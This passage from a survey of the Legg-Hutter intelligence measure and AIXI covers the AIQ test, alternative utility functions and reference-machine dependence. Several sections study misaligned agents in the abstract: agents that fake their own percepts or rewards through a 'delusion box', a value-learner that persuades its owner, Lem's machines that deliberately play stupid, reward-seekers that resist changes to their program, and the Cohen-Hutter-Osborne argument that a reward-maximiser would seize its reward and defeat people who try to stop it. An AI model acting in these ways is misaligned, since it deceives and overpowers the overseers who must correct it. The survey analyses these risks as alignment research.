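The most advanced agent was MC-AIXI (in full, MC-AIXI-CTW), an approximation to AIXI that Veness, Hutter and colleagues published in 2010 and 2011. AIXI weighs every program that fits its history, while MC-AIXI uses *context-tree weighting* (CTW), which combines the predictions of many small models that each use only a limited stretch of recent history. AIXI also examines every possible future, but MC-AIXI simulates a limited number of futures at random (a Monte Carlo method) to estimate which action will earn the most reward. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe mention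 that it learned tic-tac-toe and a version of Pac-Man with a limited view of the maze from rewards alone, without being given the rules.

In runs of 100,000 steps, Legg and Veness found that the agents ranked as expected, from lowest to highest: Random, Freq, Q(0), Q(λ), HLQ(λ) and MC-AIXI. They used 10,000 samples for every agent except MC-AIXI, which was much slower to run. MC-AIXI's score rose consistently as it simulated more futures. Letting its models look further back also helped, but the benefit seemed to level off at a depth of 8, though the margins of error were too large to be certain.

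These results agree with Legg and Hutter's earlier ranking of simple agents, which rested on argument. They also show that a finite sample can distinguish between real learning programs. The order stayed the same when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols on the tape or wrote the observation before the reward. But all these variants used BF, and a different language could favour different agents. Later theorems made this problem precise. Legg and Veness published their code, and in 2018 Ondřej Vadinský set out to repeat the experiments.

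The agents' ranking depended on the length of the run. MC-AIXI learned slowly and lost first place in shorter runs, while the other agents kept their order. Legg and Hutter had avoided choosing a single time scale, but a test with a fixed number of steps requires that choice.

Agreement with expectations is also weak evidence about what intelligence is. Researchers designed all the learning agents on the list to maximise reward, and each is roughly a more elaborate version of the one before it, so almost any sensible measure of learning would put them in a similar order. Legg and Veness said the scores "behaved sensibly" when the ranking matched their expectations, and Insa Cabrera looked for a fault in the test when the human scores didn't match his. In both cases, the researchers judged the test by what they already believed about the agents. They acknowledge this limit, writing that no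 experiment can confirm that a test of intelligence is correct.

### Does the subject want the reward?

Legg and Hutter had warned that a test based on rewards may not distinguish failing at a task from failing to find out what the task is. A test meant for animals, people and machines must also account for subjects that don't want the reward.

Halmes (2013), in *Measurements of collective machine intelligence*, explains that the food in animal tests gives the animal an incentive to get the highest possible score and so reveal its true intelligence. The score reveals this only if the animal wants the food more than it wants to do anything else at the time.

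Even then, the food has to match the score. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe suggest that a tester could hold an ape's attention by giving it a banana after every positive reward, whatever its size. But an ape that has found a way to earn 0.1 at every step has no reason to look for an action that earns 0.9, because it would get the same banana. Its score would be low even though it got every banana it could. In another example, they propose no fruit for the lowest third of the scale, one piece for the middle third and two for the highest. This reduces the problem, but the ape still gets no extra fruit for a higher reward within the same third.

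Insa Cabrera's human subjects knew from the instructions that they should collect as many positive rewards as possible, but not how to earn them. In a questionnaire afterwards, most said that they had found the test motivating. Most also said that they hadn't understood how the exercises worked until about halfway through, and had mainly acted at random before then. Someone who averaged 0 in the first half of the steps and 0.5 in the second would have an overall average of 0.25, the same as someone who understood the exercises immediately but was mediocre at following the patterns throughout.

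Insa Cabrera also deliberately hid people's running totals from them. He thought a poor total might discourage some people and spur others on, and a very high one might make some stop trying. These effects would depend on personality and not directly on intelligence. Hiding the total keeps them out of the test, but it can't make everyone care equally about the next reward.

The Q-learning program had no such difficulty, since all it does is maximise reward. The test therefore compared a program designed to pursue reward with people who pursued it because they were asked to. It is plausible that the 20 volunteers were willing to do so, and the questionnaire supports this assumption. A tester assessing an unfamiliar machine would have neither a known design nor a questionnaire to rely on.

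This question doesn't arise in the AIQ test because every learning agent in it was built to seek reward. The test can't detect skill in an agent that ignores reward. To reduce the influence of luck, Legg and Veness run each program twice, once with its rewards as they are and once with their signs reversed. An agent that ignores reward has no reason to act differently in the second run, so it can expect to lose there whatever it earns in the first. Its AIQ is therefore zero, like the random agent's. An agent could use MC-AIXI's method of predicting and planning to make a particular observation appear as often as possible. It might model the BF programs as well as MC-AIXI does, but its expected score would be zero.

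Changing the reward can help identify a lack of interest. If an ape does better for grapes than for bananas, its earlier score at least partly reflected its taste in food. If it does no better, it may have reached the limit of its ability, or it may not want grapes either. Testers know from experience which foods to try with apes. If a machine's goals are unknown, they may have no obvious reward to offer it, and so no way to run the same check.

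A subject could also have a reason to do badly. Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues included a passage by the novelist Stanisław Lem on the web page for their anYnt project, *Anytime Universal Intelligence*. Lem describes an intelligent machine that first considers whether doing a task or getting out of it would be easier, and computers that play stupid so that people will leave them in peace. On a balanced test, such a machine would have to aim for a score of about zero. A score far below that would reveal that it was failing on purpose, because consistently avoiding reward requires knowing where the reward is.

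## 2011–2025: AIXI with goals other than reward

The argument that Υ underrates some agents assumes that an agent could predict and plan as well as AIXI but pursue a goal other than reward. AIXI's equation weights the total reward in each possible future in proportion to that future's probability. It is easy to define an agent with a different goal by replacing the total reward with another utility function and leaving the probabilities and planning unchanged. From 2011 onward, researchers found that it is hard to choose a utility function that makes the agent do what its designer intended.

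### An agent that can rewrite its percepts

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, compared four agents that plan like AIXI but have different utility functions. They gave each one a *delusion box*, which stands for any mechanism that lets an agent change its own percepts. A crude example is a robot taping a photograph of a tidy room over its camera. With the box, each action has one part that acts on the world and another that programs the box, which turns each percept from the world into whatever the program specifies.

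| Agent | What it maximises | Uses the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeker | The rewards it receives | Yes |
| Goal-seeker | 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal, halved for every step of delay | Yes |
| Prediction-seeker | The number of percepts it predicts correctly | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeker | How improbable its history was under its prior, judged at a fixed later step | Not consistently |

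Suppose the reward-seeker gives probability P to there being a box, and expects an average reward of r̄ per step from honest work. Using the box is worth at least P per step, because a working box can supply the maximum reward of 1. Ignoring it is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), which assumes that the agent would get the maximum reward if there were no box. The agent therefore uses the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), if not sooner. That threshold is 2/3 if honest work yields 0.5 and about 0.91 if it yields 0.9. Exploring can bring P as close to 1 as necessary. The reward-seeker can forge the reward and let the rest of the percept through, so it doesn't have to blind itself.

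Υ also counts forged rewards, because it adds up all the rewards that reach the agent, and the world and the box together form a computable environment. In such an environment, a policy that finds the box and uses it to forge rewards scores higher than one that does the work the designer wanted to encourage.

The goal-seeker ignores reward and judges its success by its observations, but it can forge those too. Suppose it needs ten steps to reach its goal without the box, while the box can produce a convincing series of observations in three. Reaching the goal is worth 1/1,024 and forging the observations is worth P/8, so the agent prefers the box when P exceeds 1/128.

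The prediction-seeker makes few mistakes in a simple environment and many in a complex one. It can program the box to show the same percept forever and never make another mistake. Unlike the reward-seeker, these two agents have to replace their observations, so they no longer see the real environment.

Only the knowledge-seeker has a reason not to use the box. It wants to rule out as many environments as it can, but percepts it writes itself are compatible with every environment that contains a box, so it needs unaltered percepts to tell those environments apart. Ring and Orseau argue for these claims but do not prove them. Their argument about the knowledge-seeker covers a version that already knows its true environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

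They also considered environments that can rewrite the agent's program. In their simplest case, the only possible change turns the agent into a simpleton that sets its box to show only zeros. The reward-seeker then receives the maximum reward for exactly as long as its program stays intact, so it behaves like an agent whose only aim is to survive, regardless of the task behind the rewards.

### Utility computed on a model of the world

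Mennen (2012) points out in *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI* that a utility function over everything AIXI does and observes still depends only on what the agent can see, not on what is happening outside it. Replacing AIXI's rewards with such a function therefore does not remove the problem.

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, began with an example about his dogs. He cannot see or hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and are reasonably happy. His observations help build his mental model of the house, and he judges the dogs' happiness from that model. When a film on television deceives his eyes, he updates his model of a make-believe world and leaves his model of the real one unchanged.

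Hibbard's agent likewise works in two stages. It looks for the program q that best explains its history h, balancing how well the program fits against its length. Then it calculates

u(h) = Σ(z) P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z),

where z is a possible history of the model's internal states and u_q is the utility of those states. If the model implies a 90% chance that the lamp in a locked room is on, and the agent gives 1 to a lit lamp and 0 to a dark one, then the utility is 0.9. An agent of this kind can want a light to be on without wanting to see it.

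To show why this agent avoids the delusion box, Hibbard describes a world with three yes-or-no variables. They mostly follow a fixed cycle of seven states, with a 1% chance of a slip per step. The agent observes two of the variables and gains utility when its action matches the third. While it keeps observing them, it can be right every time, because the third variable always equals something it saw one step earlier. If it uses the box to write its own observations, it must predict the third variable from its memory of the cycle, and the slips accumulate. After 70 steps without looking, it would be right only about 72% of the time. The agent's model includes the effect of the box, so it can foresee this loss and doesn't use the box.

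The example suggests a general reason for honesty, since an agent needs good information to bring about a state of the world. Hibbard doesn't prove this for a broad class of agents, and it holds only if the agent still has something to learn. In a world without chance, an agent that had learned a perfect model would gain nothing from further observation.

More seriously, the designer has to define utility in terms of a model that doesn't exist yet. A function that gives 1 whenever John Smith is healthy works only if the agent can find things in its model that correspond to John Smith and to his health. If nothing matches, or several things do, the definition fails. Hibbard accepts that his approach can't work in arbitrary environments, though he expects designers to know enough about the physical world to use it there. This is a real drawback for a universal agent, because AIXI starts with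 no such knowledge. Hibbard replies that a reward signal also contains a great deal of knowledge about the environment if it accurately guides the agent's actions.

The model may also be wrong. Hibbard's note *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* replies that bad models cause much simpler disasters than delusion. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may die trying to dry their hair. That is a fair reply for mistakes that eventually show up in percepts, but some never do. Two programs can predict exactly the same percepts even though the locked room is lit in one and dark in the other. The agent can't tell by observation which is right, so it relies on the shorter program, and its judgment of whether it has achieved its goal then depends on program length.

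### Uncertainty about the right utility function

Daniel Dewey took a different approach in 2011. His agents don't start with a settled utility function but learn one, using a rule from the designer about what counts as evidence. The score of an action a is

Σ(h) P(h | a) × Σ(u) P(u | h) × u(h),

where h ranges over the complete histories that could follow and P(u | h) is the probability that u is the right utility function, given that history. As *Value learners and wireheading* explains, the agent judges each possible future by the utility functions it would consider likely if that future came about.

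A household robot that thinks its owner is equally likely to want the lamp on or off has an expected utility of 0.5 if it picks one. If it can ask first, it expects almost 1, so it asks. It needs no separate rule about consulting people, just as AIXI needs no bonus for exploring. The robot treats the owner's answer as evidence about the goal, whereas a reward-seeker would treat the owner's approval as the goal itself. The robot gains nothing by forging the answer, provided that the designer's rule gives no weight to forged answers.

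Much depends on that proviso. Suppose the robot thinks its owner is equally likely to want the plants watered or the roof mended. It always succeeds at watering the plants, for a utility of 1, but expects a utility of only 0.4 from mending the roof. If it asks honestly, its expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. But perhaps it can talk the owner into answering "plants". If the rule accepts that answer at face value, the robot expects a utility of 1 and so prefers persuasion to an honest question.

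Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection* (2015) names this problem, works out when it arises, and describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids it entirely. Another remedy is a rule of evidence that gives a coaxed answer no weight. The probabilities then stay at one half each, and coaxing earns the robot 0.5 from watering the plants, less than it would get by asking honestly. But such a rule has to cover every way a clever agent could influence what it hears, and writing one may be no easier than writing down the right utility function.

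An agent that learns its values from people could also change what those people value. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard calls this "corrupting the reward generator". His remedy is to judge outcomes at one time by the values people hold at another. A machine would then gain nothing by making everyone content with a bare room if people had wanted more beforehand. But people also change their values for good reasons, which is in some tension with this remedy, and Hibbard treats an evolving humanity as a further problem.

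### Agents that seek knowledge

Orseau (2014), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents*, raises a different objection, that AIXI isn't fully autonomous because somebody has to act as a teacher and define its rewards. Orseau's agent needs no teacher because its goal is to explore its world as well as possible. He places it halfway between Solomonoff's method, which only predicts, and AIXI.

One version maximises the expected value of

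−log₂ ξ(percepts),

where ξ is the probability that the universal prior gives to the percepts, given the agent's actions. The quantity measures surprise in bits. A percept with probability 1/2 is worth one bit, one with probability 1/8 is worth three, and one that the agent was sure of is worth nothing.

The agent might consider four deterministic environments equally likely. Action A produces one percept in two of them and a different percept in the other two, so it is worth one bit. Action B distinguishes one environment from the other three and is worth about 0.81 bits on average. Action C produces the same percept in all four, so it is worth nothing. The agent therefore starts with A. If another action can distinguish the remaining two environments, the agent knows which one it is in after two steps.

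When chance is involved, an observation can surprise an agent without teaching it anything. Every toss of a fair coin supplies one bit of surprise but no information about which environment the agent is in. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) explains that noise distracts an agent that seeks surprise from distinguishing between environments.

Orseau and colleagues (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, had already proposed an agent without this weakness, called KL-KSA. It maximises the expected value of

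Σ(ν) w(ν | h) × log₂ [w(ν | h) / w(ν)],

where w(ν) is the weight of environment ν at the start and w(ν | h) is its weight after history h. This sum measures how far the agent's beliefs have moved. A coin toss that is equally likely to come out either way in every environment leaves all the weights unchanged, so it counts for nothing. In the example with four environments, the agent can gain at most two bits, however long it lives.

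Orseau and colleagues show that KL-KSA avoids inescapable traps and learns to predict even the effects of actions it doesn't take, which AIXI may never learn to do. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) explains that knowledge-seekers learn their environments more effectively because they concentrate on exploring. AIXI has to weigh exploration against collecting reward.

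The drawback is that a knowledge-seeker uses what it learns only to learn more. In the environment that always rewards going left, it has no reason to prefer either direction once it has worked out the rule. If it then chose at random, it would earn about as much as the random agent. Reward can therefore fail to show what an agent has learned, even if the agent is better than AIXI at discovering how its world works, as a knowledge-seeker may be.

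### AIXI for any continuous utility function

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give a general treatment of AIXI's goal that covers Mennen's, Hibbard's and Orseau's proposals as special cases. They let a utility function u assign a number to every possible history, finite or infinite, so percepts no longer have to include a reward. AIXI becomes the policy that maximizes the expected value of u over the histories it could produce, under the universal prior.

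The utility function must be *continuous* to guarantee that a best policy exists. Continuity here means that a long enough beginning of a history determines its utility to any desired precision. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter without continuity, an agent can press a button once, and its utility is 1 − 1/t if it presses at step t and 0 if it never does. The agent should press at some point, but waiting one more step is always slightly better, so there is no best policy. Hutter's worker who postpones every holiday has the same problem.

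Finite histories arise because some programs stop producing percepts after a while. No algorithm can exclude all such programs in advance, so the universal prior has to include them. Suppose that only two programs still fit the history, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and that the second produces nothing after step 10. The agent's probabilities for the percept at step 11 then add up to only 0.8, which leaves open how it should interpret the missing 0.2.

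One answer is that the agent has a 20% chance of dying. The history then ends at step 10, and the utility function has to assign a value to a history of that length. The other answer is that the agent has no prediction for that 20% and could expect anything. Ordinary AIXI didn't require a choice between these answers, because both lead to the same value when rewards are never negative and can be zero.

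Wyeth and Hutter's example is a "perilous" environment with two actions. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time there is a 50% chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The first reward has a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8, and so on. Always taking action 1 is therefore worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. An agent that always takes action 2 has a 1/2 chance of receiving its first reward, a 1/4 chance of receiving its second and a 1/8 chance of receiving its third, so its policy is worth

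2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3.

If ending means death, the safe policy is better.

Reading the missing probability as ignorance can reverse the agent's choice, even when its beliefs and rewards stay the same. Wyeth and Hutter evaluate this case with a *Choquet integral*, which assumes the worst possible continuation. Here the only rewards are 1 and 2, so the worst continuation still gives 1 at every step. The risky policy therefore guarantees at least 1 per step, worth 1 in total. It also gets an extra 1 at each step before the interaction breaks off, worth 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3. Its value rises to 4/3, and the agent takes the risk.

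Wyeth and Hutter describe their analysis as exploratory. They know of no strong argument that this missing probability tends to match a real chance of death, and they don't claim that ignorance justifies assuming the worst. The Choquet version has a technical advantage, since a computer can approach its values from below under fairly broad conditions. This is often impossible for the death version when rewards can be negative. Negative rewards also make death attractive, because zero reward after death is better than negative reward at every step of life.

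The general theory guarantees that a best policy exists for a continuous utility function, whether or not the function is sensible. If utility depends on observations the agent can forge, the best policy may still be to use the delusion box.

### Would a reward-maximiser take control of its reward?

One of Wyeth and Hutter's motives for looking beyond reward is an argument that Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne published in 2022. They imagine a device that displays a number between 0 and 1 to show how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. The argument that an advanced agent would probably interfere with this arrangement rests on these premises:

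1. The agent is at least as good as a person at thinking of explanations for its reward. It will consider that the reward equals the number on the display, and also that it equals whatever number the camera sees.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it understands what it could gain by finding out which explanation is true.
3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the explanation that its designers intended. The data can't supply one, because both explanations fit all of the agent's experience.
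4. Testing them is cheap. The agent only has to hold a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera.
5. If the agent has a rich enough choice of actions, it can probably find some way to take lasting control of its reward.
6. An advanced agent will probably defeat people who try to stop it, if winning is possible at all.

A numerical example illustrates premises 2 to 4. Suppose the display usually shows 0.6, the agent has 100 steps left, and it gives the camera explanation a probability of only 10%. Without a test, it expects a total reward of 60. A test sacrifices at most one step's reward, so the agent still gets at least 59.4 if the display determines the reward. If the camera does, the agent can get 100 by leaving the card in place. The expected total with a test is therefore at least 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 59.4, or about 63.5, so the agent runs the test. Once it controls its reward, it has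 a reason to stop anyone who might take that control away. This is why Wyeth and Hutter say that AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense, whatever form of reward they chose.

Premise 3 can be challenged because designers might find a way to build in the bias they want. Premise 5 depends heavily on what the agent can do. A program that can only make legal chess moves can't hold up a card, though an agent with so few actions would also be much less useful.

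All six premises concern agents that plan to maximise their reward. AIXI does so by definition, but a neural network trained with rewards may not, as the AI researcher Alex Turner argued in the same year. During training, an algorithm uses the reward to adjust the network. When an action leads to a high reward, the algorithm strengthens whatever inside the network produced that action. This process doesn't require the network to represent reward, let alone have it as a goal. A robot rewarded for clean floors might end up with the goal of keeping floors clean, running its vacuum cleaner, or getting reward. If it never seized control of its reward during training, then training never strengthened that behaviour.

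Turner's argument shows that a trained system need not have reward as its goal, but some systems still could, and a network that planned for reward might do very well in training. This is compatible with the position of Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, who describe what a capable reward-maximiser would do, while Turner denies that training with reward reliably produces one. Which systems are reward-maximisers is an empirical question. Wyeth and Hutter add that developers now train leading AI systems mainly to predict the next piece of text, although reinforcement learning is still important.

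Turner's point matters for Υ because Υ measures how well an agent pursues its own goal only if the agent wants reward. If training with reward can leave an agent with some other goal, a tester can't tell what the agent is trying to do just from how it was trained.

### A different Υ for each utility function

Whoever replaces the reward in AIXI can make the same change in Υ. For a utility function u, the measure becomes

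Υ_u(π) = Σ(μ) 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ, u),

where V(π, μ, u) is the utility that policy π is expected to achieve in environment μ. The version of AIXI that maximises u has the highest possible Υ_u, for the same reason that ordinary AIXI has the highest Υ. AIXI's twin sister, for example, comes last on the original measure but first on the version that counts missed reward.

Scores on different versions can't be compared, since some goals are far easier than others. Someone also has to supply u before a score can be calculated, and the policy alone doesn't determine u. In the coin game, a player who wants to guess 2 and one who wants money but misjudges the coins make the same guesses.

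## 2015–2024: how the choice of reference machine changes the scores

A policy has no Υ score until someone chooses a reference machine, because K is the length of the shortest program that describes an environment in that machine's language. The invariance theorem limits the difference in K between two machines to a constant number of bits. But each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so a 10-bit difference changes the weight by a factor of about 1,000. Legg and Hutter cautioned that the choice can affect how agents compare and discussed allowing only simple machines.

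### One favoured environment, or none

Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, described a machine that makes any chosen environment count for half the score. The machine runs that environment when it reads the one-bit program 1. If a program begins with eleven zeros, the machine runs the rest as an ordinary machine would. All other programs do nothing. The chosen environment has a weight of 1/2, and all the others together have less than 0.001. The machine is still universal, and its interpreter for ordinary programs is only 11 bits long. If the chosen environment rewards winning at chess, a Deep Blue that won every game would score close to the maximum, although Legg and Hutter used Deep Blue as their example of an agent with a low score.

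Giving environments equal weights would remove this bias, but it would make the measure useless for comparing agents. Hibbard considered environments with a limited number of internal states, where the current state and the agent's action determine the next state, the observation and the reward. He gave equal weight to all environments with the same number of states and required that an environment never return to a state it has left. Under these conditions every agent gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards.

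A case with two steps, two actions and rewards of 0 or 1 shows why. Each action has its own reward at each step, so there are 16 possible environments. An agent that goes left and receives a 1 has narrowed them down to eight, but either action gives a 1 at the second step in four of those eight. Its experience doesn't help it choose, so every policy averages 1/2 per step. The general proof pairs each environment with others that differ from it in only one reward. The agent reaches that reward with the same history in all of them, so it can't adapt its action to the difference.

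Hibbard thought it realistic to assume that an environment never returns to an earlier state, because some irreversible process is always under way in the physical universe. Under that assumption, if all environments have equal weight, an environment's past carries no information about its future. He concluded that a useful measure needs weights that let agents learn from experience, not that intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter had answered the no-free-lunch objection by pointing to their weights, but the reference machine sets those weights, so the strength of their answer depends on which machine is chosen.

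Hibbard also doubted that Occam's razor justifies the weights in Υ. Solomonoff's method treats programs as answers, and shorter answers are better. The measure instead treats programs as questions, and longer programs are harder questions, which arguably deserve more weight. (Hibbard mentions in the shorter version he published in 2009 that reviewers discouraged this point.) The weights in Υ also differ from a forecaster's weights in that they are not gradually corrected by data.

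### Why data correct a prediction but not a policy

Suppose a reference machine assigns odds of 128 to 1 (7 bits) to the hypothesis "fair coin" over the true hypothesis "always heads". Each head halves those odds, so they are even after seven tosses. A forecaster using a poorly chosen machine makes a few extra mistakes at the start.

Now suppose going left gives a reward of 0.1 at every step. On this machine, the prior odds are again 128 to 1 for the hypothesis that going right ends all reward forever, against the true hypothesis that going right gives a reward of 1 at every step. The agent therefore expects about 0.008 (1/129) per step from going right, so it goes left. Both hypotheses predict the same reward for going left, so the odds are still 128 to 1 after a million steps. Because of the same 7 bits, the agent now loses nine tenths of the available reward forever.

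In *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010), Orseau attributed the difficulty of proving AIXI optimal to this difference between passive prediction and action. He also proved that AIXI is sometimes suboptimal in a certain sense. The example above has only two hypotheses, whereas AIXI considers every computable environment, so it might seem that AIXI would always have enough reason to try going right.

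### A prior that punishes leaving a policy

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* shows that there need not be. Leike and Hutter call a weighting universal if it gives every environment in the class some positive weight, with a total of at most 1. A computer must also be able to approach the weights from below. Changing the weights in this way amounts to changing the reference machine. They construct what they call the *dogmatic prior* as follows:

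1. Choose any computable policy, such as "always go left", and a small number ε.
2. Define an environment ν that gives percepts with the same probabilities as the ordinary universal mixture for as long as the agent follows the policy. At the first departure the reward drops to 0 and stays there, which Leike and Hutter call hell.
3. Give ν a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2.

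Every environment still has a positive weight, so the new prior is universal. With ε at 0.01, ν is 100 times as likely as the ordinary mixture. As long as the agent follows the policy, ν and the mixture assign the same probability to every percept, so the agent's percepts don't change those odds.

Values here run from 0 to 1. If AIXI departs from the policy, it gets nothing in ν and at most 1 in the ordinary mixture, so it expects at most

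0.01 / 1.01 ≈ 0.0099.

AIXI therefore keeps to the policy as long as the policy's expected future reward under the ordinary mixture is above 0.01. If going left gives a reward of 0.1 at every step, AIXI soon learns to expect 0.1 and never goes right.

The policy can be bad. Leike and Hutter mention a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, and a policy that gets only every third bit right. AIXI with a prior dogmatic about that policy averages a reward of 1/3 per step, while tossing a coin would average 1/2. In a row of slot machines, AIXI can get stuck on any machine whose average reward is above zero. A dogmatic prior can trap almost any agent that plans with weighted hypotheses, not just AIXI. One exception is an agent whose horizon keeps growing and that considers only ergodic Markov decision processes. No mistake is permanent in those processes, so none of the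 agent's hypotheses can contain hell.

Leike and Hutter's other construction, the *indifference prior*, works for an agent with a limited lifetime of m steps. Their machine reads the first m bits of each program as a key and swaps left and right at each step where the key has a 1. All keys are equally long, so for every program in which going left is rewarded at some step, there is an equally long one in which going right is rewarded. The earlier bits of the key give no information about the later ones. Every policy therefore has the same expected reward, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. Hibbard had thought it would be interesting to find a universal machine on which all agents score the same, and this is one, though only for limited lifetimes.

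### How low AIXI can score

AIXI has the highest Υ only if it and the measure use the same reference machine. The table shows what Leike and Hutter proved can happen when the machines differ. ε can be any positive number, however small.

| Given | Choose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The measure's prior | AIXI's prior | AIXI scores less than ε above the lowest possible score |
| AIXI's prior | The measure's prior | AIXI scores at most ε, and the highest possible score is at least 1 − ε |
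| Any computable policy | The measure's prior | The policy scores less than ε below the highest possible score |

The result in the top row relies on AIXI's twin, which minimises reward. A finite table can copy the twin's actions for as many steps as matter to the score, and a dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow the table. AIXI still maximises expected reward given its beliefs, but it earns about as little as the twin. The prior has to be extremely dogmatic, because ε must be smaller than the tiny expected reward of the twin's policy.

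The result in the middle row needs much less. Suppose 99% of the measure's weight is on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to no reward ever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, and a policy with a different first action scores at least 0.99. This environment is one half of HeavenHell, where no agent has any history to learn from, so AIXI's low score reflects bad luck more than stupidity, but luck still affects Υ. Hibbard had warned that lucky early actions in simple environments may count for more than good actions in difficult ones, and he had sketched an environment that gives AIXI nothing for its first n steps and gives a rival the maximum.

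The reference machine can be chosen so that the measure gives most of its weight to environments that punish any departure from a particular policy. Leike and Hutter point out that even "do nothing" can then score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

### Every policy is Pareto optimal

Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal for any reference machine. Leike and Hutter show that this does not set AIXI apart, because every policy is Pareto optimal when the class of environments contains all computable ones.

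The player who always guesses 2 in the coin game is Pareto optimal. Otherwise, some rival policy would do at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies would then have to act differently after some history that both could produce. But there is an environment that reproduces that history's percepts whatever the agent does, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent's next action matches the player's and 0 forever if it doesn't. The rival does worse there, which contradicts the assumption. Leike and Hutter call these "buddy environments". They are always computable, even if the player's policy is not, because each program needs to contain only one finite history and one action. AIXI's twin sister is Pareto optimal for the same reason.

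### Exact scores on a special machine

The theorems about AIXI compare scores without calculating them. In 2024, Alexander and Pedersen calculated some exactly in *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence*, using a version of the measure that allows negative rewards. They start with a symmetric machine, on which reversing the sign of every reward in an environment doesn't change its complexity, and break the symmetry for one environment, μ. On the new machine, the program 1 runs μ, 01 runs μ with the signs of its rewards reversed, and 001 followed by any program for the symmetric machine runs that program.

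For an agent that ignores reward, gains and losses cancel as they do in the AIQ test, except in μ and its reversed counterpart, which have weights of 1/2 and 1/4. Such an agent therefore scores exactly

(1/2 − 1/4) × V(π, μ) = V(π, μ) / 4.

If μ gives a reward of 0.8 at the start and nothing afterwards, all these agents score 0.2, whatever they do.

In another example, μ is a "Garden of Eden". The agent starts with a reward of 1 and loses it the first time it takes a forbidden action. An agent that never takes this action scores 1/4. An agent that takes it with 1% probability at each step has about a 37% chance of still having its reward after 100 steps, while one that takes it with 99% probability has almost no chance. Both score 0, because both will almost certainly take the forbidden action eventually. Alexander and Pedersen find this paradoxical, since the more careful agent does better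 over any finite time. They propose measuring intelligence in hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely small quantities, so that the careful agent scores slightly higher.

They expect critics to call the machine contrived, and reply with the conjecture that similar paradoxes probably exist on familiar machines, where the sum is too hard to calculate. They acknowledge that a discount factor would also remove the tie. The paradox therefore has as much to do with adding up reward over an unlimited future as with the machine, which makes a single environment determine the whole score.

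### The search for a natural machine

The obvious response to these results is to forbid strange machines. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, and hope the proofs will guide the search for a natural one. They describe Markus Müller's 2010 attempt to find natural machines using a process that moves at random from one universal machine to another, where a move is more likely if the interpreter it needs is short. The machines visited most would be the natural ones if the process settled into a stable pattern, but Müller proved that no such pattern exists.

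Another proposal is to accept only machines with short interpreters to and from some agreed reference machine. This doesn't settle which machine to agree on, and it might not exclude the dogmatic prior. With ε at 0.01, ordinary programs need about 7 extra bits to run on the dogmatic machine. The interpreter in the other direction mainly has to describe the reference machine, the policy and ε, which takes few bits for a policy like "always go left". The rule is better at excluding the indifference prior, whose machine needs m extra bits for a lifetime of m steps.

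Hibbard preferred an ordinary programming language with numerical actions and observations, and upper and lower limits on program length. Short programs in such a language tend to respond to similar actions in similar ways, as much of the physical world does. He accepted that this tilts the measure towards our world, because he thought our idea of intelligence comes from using our minds there. In an ordinary language, a program in which going right ends all reward is also about as long as one in which going right gives the maximum reward forever, so the two get similar weight. This seems the most practical proposal, but there are many ordinary languages, and nobody has shown that they would rank agents in the same order.

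### Guarantees for the long run

Another reply is to judge agents by what they eventually achieve, which needn't depend on the reference machine. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) defined a strong and a weak version of this standard. An agent is strongly optimal if the gap between its expected future reward and the best still possible shrinks to zero, and weakly optimal if the gap shrinks to zero on average over time. They proved that no agent can meet the strong standard, and that an incomputable agent can meet the weak one for some ways of discounting future reward. AIXI explores too little to meet even the weak standard. BayesExp, an agent Lattimore described in 2013, adds periods of exploration and is weakly optimal whichever reference machine is used.

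*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent In General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presents an agent that achieves the strong version in all computable environments if its horizon is bounded. The 2011 proof covered only deterministic agents, but this agent decides at random when to explore.

Leike and Hutter doubt that long-run optimality is a good standard. It compares an agent with the best that is *still* possible, so an agent that has entered hell counts as optimal from then on. It also requires a lot of exploration, and BayesExp will try actions that it predicts are very likely to be disastrous. Long-run optimality implies nothing about an agent's Υ score. Υ limits the total reward in each environment, so most of that reward has arrived by some finite step, and an agent can satisfy either version of optimality after missing nearly all of it.

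### Accepting that intelligence is relative to a prior

The remaining option is to accept that the scores depend on the reference machine. Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) described AIXI as "completely and essentially uniquely defined", unlike frameworks that leave the choice of prior open. In 2015, Leike and Hutter called AIXI a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the machine, though they thought it might still serve as a gold standard for AI.

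The abstract of Hutter, Quarel and Catt's student textbook, *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2024), still calls AIXI "the theoretical gold standard for intelligent behavior". It also says that AIXI learns to act optimally in unknown environments. Without further conditions, that claim is stronger than the 2015 results support.

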